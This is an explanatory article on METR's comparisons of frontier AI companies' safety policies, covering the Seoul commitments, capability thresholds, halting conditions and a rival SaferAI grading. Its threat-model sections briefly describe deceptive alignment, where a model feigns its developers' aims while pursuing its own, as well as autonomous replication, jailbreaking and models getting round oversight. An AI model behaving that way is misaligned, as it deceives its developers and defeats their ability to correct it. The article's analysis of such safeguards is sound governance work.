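# METR's "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies" and its list of published company policies

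## What did companies promise at Seoul, and why did METR compare their policies?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares AI companies' safety policies, which set out how the companies will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Some companies call these documents "safety frameworks". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the first version in August 2024, when three companies had a detailed policy. The current edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers twelve companies. METR also keeps a public list of the companies that have published a safety policy.

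At an AI summit in Seoul, three months before the first version of "Common Elements" came out, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise only outlined what a policy should contain, so METR looked for the detail in the three policies that already existed.

### METR and the first safety policies

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. A few months earlier, it had set out the idea of a safety policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states in advance what level of AI ability it can handle with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying models, or stop making them more capable, until the protections improve. METR thought a good policy should cover limits, protections,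 evaluation, response and accountability.

One of its examples concerned a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would need deployment mitigations, which are measures that stop users from misusing a released model, such as training it to refuse or monitoring its outputs. The developer would also need security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the safeguards. A developer without adequate mitigations would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If its security was inadequate, it would have to protect the weights as far as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security was strong enough.

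METR hoped that both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry could accept such policies, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it reworded its post because some readers feared it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation. It hoped that several developers would adopt policies, third parties would compare and criticise them, and regulators could later start from policies that had already been tried. In August 2024 METR compared the policies itself, though it offered little criticism.

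Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, but it drew on METR's idea. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level has stricter requirements than the one below, and Anthropic committed to pause when it could not meet them.

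The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before its own AI summit in November 2023, it asked several companies to describe their practice in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling" (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December (OpenAI, *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments*, 2025). The framework grades a model's risk in each of several categories as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations. Google DeepMind was the third company to announce such a policy, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Its policy set "Critical Capability Levels" in four fields: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024).

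### What the companies agreed to

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The first sixteen signatories included the three companies that already had a policy (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). The others were Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI, Inflection AI and Cohere from North America; Mistral AI from France; Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported four additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

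The core of the text is four numbered paragraphs in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

- **Paragraph I, assessment.** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **Paragraph II, thresholds.** They will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
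- **Paragraph III, mitigations.** They will explain how they will find and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- **Paragraph IV, processes.** They will lay down what happens if a model reaches a threshold, and will go on developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below. In the extreme they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

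Four further paragraphs cover continued investment in this work, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, showing how they had met all of these commitments.

The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for a missed deadline and no body to judge whether a policy is good enough. A company may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company makes that judgment. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". The article also noted that, according to Politico, three of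 four major developers that had voluntarily agreed in November 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet done so by late April 2024. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul text but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

The Seoul commitments don't define how much risk is "intolerable", which is their largest gap. Companies may base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, where and how people use the model, or other factors. They should consult "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they chose each threshold, give examples, and make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. Two signatories could meet all of these requirements and still accept very different levels of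 risk.

The text doesn't define "severe" either, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy had at least roughly quantified catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Frontier AI" covers only models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company trailing the leaders has some room to argue that it has nothing to assess.

At the summit, 27 countries and the EU stated only an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, called it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous.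 She was pleased that so many parties had agreed to set them out, though under the agreement each company would set its own.

### The August 2024 comparison

By the summer of 2024, thirteen of the sixteen signatories still had to publish a safety policy, and only three companies had ever written a detailed one. METR's stated aim was modest, to describe what those three policies had in common and to quote them. But for a company that hadn't started writing and faced a February deadline, the comparison was close to a set of worked examples.

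The report takes one component at a time. METR defines it in a sentence, gives a short overview with references to technical research, and then reproduces the relevant passages from the policies, with page numbers. It does not score the companies or ask whether they had kept to what they wrote. Each component is a common element, and in 2024 there were eight:

1. **Covered threat models.** A threat model is a described path by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. Attached to it is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer added new protections.
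2. **Model weight security**, rising with the model's abilities.
3. **Deployment mitigations**, which rise in the same way.
4. **Conditions for halting** deployment and, if necessary, development.
5. **Full capability elicitation**, the work testers do to bring out everything a model can do, so that a test does not underestimate it. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the ability to fulfil it.
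6. **Timing and frequency of evaluations.** Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. OpenAI's figure was twofold, and Google DeepMind was "aiming" for sixfold.
7. **Accountability**, such as outside audits or oversight by the board.
8. **Updating the policy** over time.

METR built this list from what the three policies shared, so all three contain every element. The number of policies that contain a given element, its presence count, became informative only in 2025, when METR applied a slightly longer list to twelve companies.

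METR named four threat models under the first element: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new servers and earning the money to keep running) and automated AI research. "Common" slightly overstates the overlap, because METR quoted all three companies on biological weapons and replication but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned cyber threats mainly as an area where the company expected to develop tests.

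METR's central claim is that the shared elements "expand on the high-level objectives" of the Seoul commitments. The content mostly supports this. Thresholds correspond to paragraph II, model weight security and deployment mitigations to paragraph III, and halting conditions to paragraph IV. But the three companies cannot have written their policies to carry out the commitments, because all three policies are older. The policies also match the commitments less closely in places than the shared headings suggest. Paragraph IV ends with a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations fail. Anthropic committed to pause, and OpenAI committed to stop developing any model whose risk stayed "critical" after mitigation. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", which gives it an alternative to halting.

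### One threshold, written three ways

Paragraph II of the Seoul text calls for a threshold but doesn't specify what it should be. METR's method adds specific examples from company policies. These are the thresholds METR found for biological weapons. OpenAI's four-step scale is represented by its "high" level, because a model still at that level after mitigation could not be released.

| Policy | Who gets help from the model | What the help lets them do |
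|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 | Anyone intent on misuse, with non-state attackers the first concern | Cause catastrophic harm, at a risk substantially above that from search engines and textbooks |
| OpenAI, "high" | An expert, or anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course | For the expert, develop a novel threat; for the other, create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |
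| Google DeepMind, two separate levels | A non-expert, or an expert with a PhD or more | For the non-expert, develop known biological threats; for the expert, develop novel ones that could cause a high-severity incident |

The thresholds are similar in that all three companies focus on what a model adds to what people could already do without it. Two of them also distinguish an amateur with a known pathogen from a specialist with a new one. Anthropic's threshold is different because it covers deliberate catastrophe in general. The company named biological weapons only as its "first area of effort" and was still developing the tests.

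The policies differed more on what should happen at the threshold. Anthropic specified measures for Level 3, including security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. OpenAI would not deploy a model until mitigations had lowered its score to "medium". Google DeepMind listed possible mitigations by level but called the deployment options illustrative.

A model has to help "significantly", "meaningfully" or "substantially" to cross a threshold, but none of the three companies put a number on these words, and each company's own testers decide when a model meets the standard. The companies were fairly open about this. OpenAI called its levels "speculative", and Anthropic wrote that the evaluations were "fundamentally difficult". Measured against paragraph II, each company had a threshold and some explanation of it, but it is much less clear whether an outsider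 could tell that a model had crossed it.

### The November 2024 revision, and the position now

METR revised the report in November 2024, mainly because Anthropic had replaced its policy. METR swapped the old passages for ones from Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October. Under the 2023 policy, early signs of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks, triggered Level 3. In the 2024 policy they became a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not call for Level 3 protections. The interval for catching improvements that come without extra computing power also went from three months to six.

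In other respects the new policy was more definite. It set a threshold for automated AI research, which filled a gap in METR's August comparison. A model would meet the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up progress. The policy also required a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company had followed its own procedures. METR kept the same elements and added a conclusion, along with OpenAI's finding that two of its models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had reached "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.

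That finding had already put METR's August statement that language models gave no substantially better help with biological weapons than a search engine out of date. METR's remarks from the same month that models had made limited progress on replication and had an "emerging" ability to exploit software flaws are now out of date too. In the 2025 edition, METR no longer made the search-engine comparison and quoted OpenAI's judgment that some of its models, before mitigations, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

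The three original policies have also been replaced. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's, OpenAI has moved to a second version, and Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework that September and amended it again in April 2026. Laws have also begun to cover some of the commitments that companies made voluntarily at Seoul. Since the 2025 edition of its report, METR has presented the companies' wording alongside the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. AI developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

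## What did the 2025 update find in twelve policies?

In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR extended its comparison from three safety policies to twelve. The nine additions came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Magic, which builds coding models, already had a policy in August 2024, but METR had mentioned it only in a footnote. xAI's policy was still a draft.

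METR found that the nine newer policies mostly had the same components as the original three. Each common element appeared in at least seven of the twelve policies, both in March and when METR revised the report on 9 December 2025. But only five policies contained every element in March, and six in December.

### How eight elements became nine

METR renamed the element "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds". It kept the element's definition but moved threat models to a separate comparison. This distinguishes companies that only name a danger from those that also set a point at which they will act. Naver, for example, names biochemical weapons and loss of control as risks, but METR does not credit it with thresholds.

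METR also split the old element on halting into one for deployment and one for development. All three companies on the 2024 list had provisions on both, but in March just six of the twelve did. Naver and Amazon had conditions only for holding back a release, Magic had them only for stopping development, and Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had neither.

The table gives METR's presence counts, out of twelve.

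| Common element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Policies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
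| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

The original three policies contain all nine elements in both versions, so they add three to every count. Among the nine new policies, only four include capability elicitation and six include thresholds.

The newcomers also differ in how many of the nine elements their policies contain. G42 and Microsoft had all nine from the start, and Meta did by December. Amazon had eight both times, and Magic had seven. Cohere went from three to four and Nvidia from three to five, though not every such change came from a new policy text.

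### Thresholds and protections

Microsoft defines its capability thresholds in words. Its "high" level for weapons covers a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone, such as a person with a science education, who wants to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Microsoft says thresholds of this kind are more flexible while the science of testing is at an early stage.

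If a Magic model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned mitigations to its policy before substantial further development or public release. An outsider could check such a score fairly easily, but it measures programming skill, so Magic can use it only to decide when to start testing for dangerous capabilities. Magic has separate, "illustrative" thresholds for those capabilities. One is met if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

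xAI's draft also relied on benchmarks, but with the numbers left open. For a virology test on which expert virologists average 22.1 per cent, it gave the threshold as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example. By December xAI had settled on a different kind of limit for biology and chemistry: a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions.

Google DeepMind ties the required level of model weight security, the second element, to what the model can do, using a scale from the research institute RAND. Under its December entry, a model that reaches the threshold for weapons of mass destruction needs level 2, which should defeat most opportunistic professional attackers. A model that substantially accelerates AI research needs level 3, which should defeat criminal syndicates and insiders. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, the company recommends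 level 4, which should defeat most standard operations by leading cyber powers, and says the whole field would have to adopt that level.

Cohere lists general security controls such as multifactor authentication, device monitoring, penetration testing and rewards for reporting bugs. It restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to other systems, but the controls METR quotes do not become stricter as models become more capable.

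G42 has four levels of deployment mitigations, which depend on the model's weights staying secure. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to reliably get weapons advice by jailbreaking the model (finding prompts that get round its safeguards). At level 4, the safeguards should hold against a concerted attempt with state support. Nvidia has a much narrower provision. It will limit customers' freedom to retrain frontier models with its customisation software, because retraining could make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Cohere, which METR added to this count in December, uses blocklists, automated classifiers and human review to catch unsafe outputs.

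### When a company would stop

Amazon says it will not deploy a model that exceeds one of its thresholds until it has found adequate safeguards. Anthropic's commitment also covers models already in use. If interim measures can't reduce the risk enough, it will withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Naver writes more vaguely that "in theory" there may be special-purpose systems that it should not deploy.

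xAI joined the count for halting deployment in December through its numerical limits for release. Besides the limit on restricted questions, it requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

Stopping development is a larger step, and METR gives two reasons a company might need to take it. First, a half-trained model may already be dangerous enough to be worth stealing, while the company's security is still too weak to protect it. Second, developers can detect and correct some problems only during training, such as deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own.

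The two kinds of halt should be kept separate because they can have different triggers. G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't reach the necessary level of deployment mitigation, and must pause work on the model's capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security. Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable as one it had not managed to secure, and could delete the unsecured model's weights. Magic would also halt if its own dangerous-capability tests weren't ready in time. Nvidia was added to the count in December because its policy refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

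### Testing

To elicit a model's capabilities, testers can retrain it to stop refusing, give it tools such as web search or code execution, or improve the prompts. Anthropic tests models without their safety training because it assumes attackers may jailbreak or steal a model. Microsoft wants testers' efforts to reflect the resources of the attackers in its threat models. G42 may test a model in Arabic or Hindi if it made the model for that language.

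Meta gives the models it tests the tools an attacker might use, but it may also consider what the attacker lacks, such as money, computing power or a laboratory, which could lower its estimate of the risk. In its second policy, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

Companies also have to decide how often to repeat the tests, because a model can gain abilities after its first evaluation through further training or better tools. Naver aims to test for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It suggests using computing power as a rough indicator of that increase. Microsoft runs its first-stage assessment during and after the main phase of training, before deployment, and at least every six months. Any model that shows frontier abilities then gets a deeper assessment.

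G42 will presume that one of its models is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold.

In 2024, the three original companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all tied testing to a multiple of effective compute. In December 2025, Anthropic still used a fourfold increase as a trigger, but the passages that METR quotes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer instead to new deployments and meaningful gains in capability. The number of policies counted as including this element stayed at nine only because Meta replaced xAI in the count.

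### Oversight and revision

Accountability covers both a company's internal checks and outside scrutiny. Companies differ in who makes the final decision. Naver gives it to the board or its risk management committee, while Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. G42 has a governance board of its general counsel and three executives responsible for AI and technology risk, and it promises an annual external review of the policy. Magic requires a quarterly report to its directors on its progress in implementing its policy and its models' scores on the benchmarks. Anthropic's third-party review covers only procedure, not whether the results were good.

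The last element, updating the policy, is the only one that all twelve had both times. Companies need to revise their policies because knowledge of the risks and how to test for them is still developing. Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months and Amazon revisits its policy at least once a year, whereas Cohere gives no interval. Revision can also loosen a policy. Magic may raise its benchmark threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread safely, and Microsoft expects that it may remove some requirements and add others as the science advances.

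### Which dangers the policies cover

A threshold only helps against dangers the company has thought to look for. The following is based on METR's list of threat models for each policy.

| Threat model | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | All except Cohere | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | The same nine and Anthropic |
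| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon | The same six |
| Loss of control, including deceptive or misaligned models | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI | The same three |
| Persuasion or manipulation | OpenAI, Nvidia | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Autonomous replication | OpenAI, Magic | Magic |

METR calls biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research the most common threat models. Nearly all of the policies cover biological weapons, but only half cover automated AI research. Meta also mentions automated AI research, but as something that could strengthen a model's other dangerous abilities.

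The December update lists Anthropic under cyberattack, but Anthropic's policy treats cyber operations as a capability to be investigated and sets no fixed threshold for them. METR's text still describes them as a possible addition to a future policy.

OpenAI changed its list the most. Its first policy tracked persuasion, with a "critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The second dropped that category, narrowed the weapons category to biological and chemical threats, and replaced "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement". OpenAI moved autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research categories, which it wants to study before tracking them formally.

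Google DeepMind, by contrast, added an "exploratory" threshold for manipulation, which covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also replaced the term "deceptive alignment" with the broader "misalignment".

Autonomous replication lost the most prominence. It was one of METR's four main threat models in August 2024, but by December 2025 only the entry for Magic's policy still listed it separately.

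Companies that share a threat model still measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, the Anthropic policy in the March report compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year. OpenAI's second policy uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, so its baseline may rise as those improve.

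For automated research, the companies try to define their thresholds by how much AI progress would speed up. Anthropic's upper threshold, as METR quoted it in March, is two years of average progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress would be a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which it rounded to a thousandfold. OpenAI's "critical" level includes a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example in March, but its December entry describes the threshold as a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", with no figure.

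### METR's conclusion and its exceptions

METR concluded that many of the original elements "still hold" despite the nine additions, and repeated this unchanged in December. The counts support "many", but some of the supporting statements are too broad. METR wrote that "nearly every policy" has capability thresholds, but the count is nine of twelve. It also described the policies in general as committing to halt development, deployment or both. By METR's own lists, three policies committed to neither in March, and Cohere's still committed to neither in December.

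The summary's statement that "all three policies" express an intention to explore accountability mechanisms is out of date. It refers to the companies in the 2024 report. For the twelve companies, the correct figures are ten in March and twelve in December.

METR names four policies that differ substantially from the rest. Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophe. Cohere's policy is about risks to its business customers, and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Nvidia includes large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. xAI and Magic differ in relying heavily on benchmark scores.

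The December edition was still on METR's website in November 2026. It quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer current.

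## How much do the counts say about the strength of a policy?

METR's counts show whether a policy has wording on a topic, but not how firm that wording is. In a footnote to the December 2025 edition, METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. In another footnote, METR notes that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. METR therefore had no common standard for judging whether a policy is sufficient.

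It also gives no rule for how much wording earns a mark, though readers can check the marks against the passages it prints.

### What METR accepts as a halting condition

In December, METR counted eight policies as having conditions for halting development. To be useful to an outsider, such a condition should specify what triggers the halt, what stops, and when work may resume. The table shows which of these details appear in the passages METR quotes.

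| Policy | Trigger | What stops | When work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model in training matches or exceeds one that needs Level 3 security, which is not yet in place | Training | When the security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is enough |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "critical" threshold before OpenAI has specified safeguards for it | Further development | When OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the standard |
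| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Development | When Meta has identified adequate mitigations |
| Microsoft | Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | When mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
| G42 | G42 can't reach the required security level | Work on the model's capabilities | Not stated |
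| Magic | A model passes the benchmark threshold before Magic's danger tests are ready | Further development | When the tests are ready |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated as a halt | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nvidia | "When necessary" | Development | Not stated |

Nvidia, G42 and Anthropic get the same mark, although their conditions for pausing differ. Nvidia's policy has a single sentence about pausing "when necessary", and it doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary or who would decide. G42's condition is also short, but it requires G42 to pause and depends on security levels that the policy defines. Anthropic's condition is more detailed still.

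Google DeepMind's entry is harder to justify than its place among the original three policies might suggest. METR quotes the same passage for halting development and halting deployment, and the passage only gives examples of when a model's risk would be acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to stop work otherwise, though a reader can infer that it would. One example is that the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities, so weak security at other companies could make weak security at Google DeepMind acceptable.

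The nine entries for halting deployment are just as mixed. xAI's limits are the most precise. A tester can check its limit on how often a model answers restricted questions, but that limit doesn't measure how dangerous the answers would be. If a model answered exactly one in 20 and each question were independent, someone who asked 20 questions would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. xAI built the benchmark for internal use with the biosecurity group SecureBio, so the result is hard for outsiders to reproduce. Its other limit, on the honesty test MASK, would allow xAI to deploy a model that lied 49 per cent of the time.

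OpenAI's policy sounds stricter but leaves more to judgement. For this element, METR quotes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that can find safeguards insufficient and recommend others. The chief executive or a designate then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Elsewhere METR quotes a firmer commitment not to deploy a model at the "high" threshold until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has done so.

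### The rise from 84 to 89

Twelve policies and nine elements make 108 pairs. METR marked 84 of them (78 per cent) as present in March 2025 and 89 (82 per cent) in December. Both times, it marked all nine elements as present in the three policies from which it first drew its list. Without those three policies, the counts are 57 out of 81 (70 per cent) and 62 out of 81 (77 per cent).

Six policies had all nine elements in December, so readers can't use the table to rank them, and none of the six could gain a mark by becoming stricter.

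Most of the rise since March probably came from METR reading the same texts differently. METR added six marks and removed one. Two of the additions and the removal concern xAI, which had replaced its draft with a final policy. The other four additions were for Cohere's deployment mitigations, Meta's timing of evaluations, and Nvidia's accountability and conditions for halting development, but these three companies' policies do not appear to have changed. In early December 2025, METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The December report also quotes Cohere's document as the "first published version" and Meta's as the "first iteration".

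If METR had given those four marks in March, the total would have been 88 and would have risen by only one mark by December, instead of five. The counts are therefore poor evidence that policies became more complete during 2025. METR's summary of the December edition mentions updated policies and new legal guidance but does not mention any recoding.

Some of the recoding looks like an overdue correction. Nvidia's policy describes separate risk teams with authority to intervene in development timelines and product launches, which fits METR's definition of accountability well. Meta's new mark is more doubtful. In the passage METR quotes, Meta says it evaluates a first checkpoint (a saved version of a model during training) and tests further if the results warrant it, but gives no interval for repeating the tests.

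### A graded comparison

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' policies. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria were grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

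Each policy received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with partial credit for vague or incomplete commitments. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". One researcher first scored the policies under three of the headings and another scored them under governance, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

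The results look very different from METR's.

| Policy | METR's elements, December 2025 (of 9) | Stelling and colleagues' score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33 |
| G42 | 9 | 24 |
| Meta | 9 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18 |
| Amazon | 8 | 18 |
| xAI | 6 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16 |
| Magic | 7 | 11 |
| Naver | 5 | 10 |
| Cohere | 4 | 8 |

The median score is 18 per cent. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a policy that matched the best company on each criterion. It is 54 per cent, three times the median.

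The policies with the fewest elements also tend to score lowest. But scores range from 18 to 34 per cent among the six policies with all nine elements, and Microsoft's, which is one of the six, scores no higher than Amazon's, which has eight.

The overall levels differ because the two assessments use different standards. METR based its elements on what existing policies contained, so a high proportion of marks was likely. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, since it reflects what they think a mature industry should have. Their criteria include a stated limit on acceptable risk, a process for finding unknown dangers, and internal audit. METR counts none of these as a separate element, so a policy can have all of METR's nine elements and still lack them.

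Partial credit also shows how much policies with the same METR mark can differ. METR credits both Amazon and xAI with model weight security. On the corresponding criterion, Amazon scores 74 per cent for nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. xAI scores zero because it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR credits nine policies with timing and frequency of evaluations, but seven of the twelve score 10 per cent or less for specifying how often the company will test. At least four of the nine that METR credits must therefore score that low.

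The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is largest in governance, at 20 and 75 per cent, compared with 17 and 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy governance practices such as risk committees from each other or from banks, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. They add that a commitment that works for one company may not suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five developers they regard as leading scored best, possibly because companies with less capable models risk little by promising more.

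The grades are open to dispute too. On commitments to halt development, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI get the top score of 50 per cent, while G42 gets 25 per cent or less. Yet G42 writes that it must pause, while xAI writes only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. METR's decision not to credit xAI with a commitment to halt development seems sounder. Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable threshold for its deployment safeguards, which seems inconsistent with xAI's limit of one answer in 20. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third.

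The scores also don't show whether a company's protections would work. The researchers say they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores don't show whether a company keeps its promises, either. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although it had promised in its policy to share such results.

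### Revisions that left the counts unchanged or higher

Between March and December 2025, xAI's total rose from five elements to six. Over the same period, according to Stelling and colleagues, its policy became weaker in several respects. The February draft committed xAI to external testing of its safeguards, but the August version says only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also said xAI would immediately notify law enforcement of certain threats, which the August version says it "may" do. The August version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, a month after xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

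Google DeepMind kept all nine elements when it moved from its second framework to its third in September 2025, but it merged two cyber thresholds into one and replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through further testing and threat modelling. Now it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes that necessary. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

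Stelling and colleagues caution that looser wording doesn't prove looser practice, and that some original commitments may have been badly calibrated. They complain that neither company explained the changes well enough for outsiders to tell.

### Vague thresholds and neutral description

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticised such policies in *Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?* METR summarises the article as saying that the thresholds are "underspecified" and the mitigations not conservative enough. The graded study supports the first point. Eight of the twelve policies score 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and none defines acceptable risk by both the severity and the likelihood of harm. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but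 does not say what chance of it the company would accept.

METR links to the article from its own list. It doesn't answer the criticism directly, but it says that listing a policy is not an endorsement and that it hopes to enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". This is a good defence of the excerpts, but a weaker one of the counts. Nvidia's sentence is easy to criticise because METR printed it beside the stronger commitments of other companies. Anyone who reads only the table learns that Nvidia has a halting condition, but not what it is.

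### What changed in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the new document did not replace the policy METR had quoted. The new document covers released models, but applies to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting round oversight.

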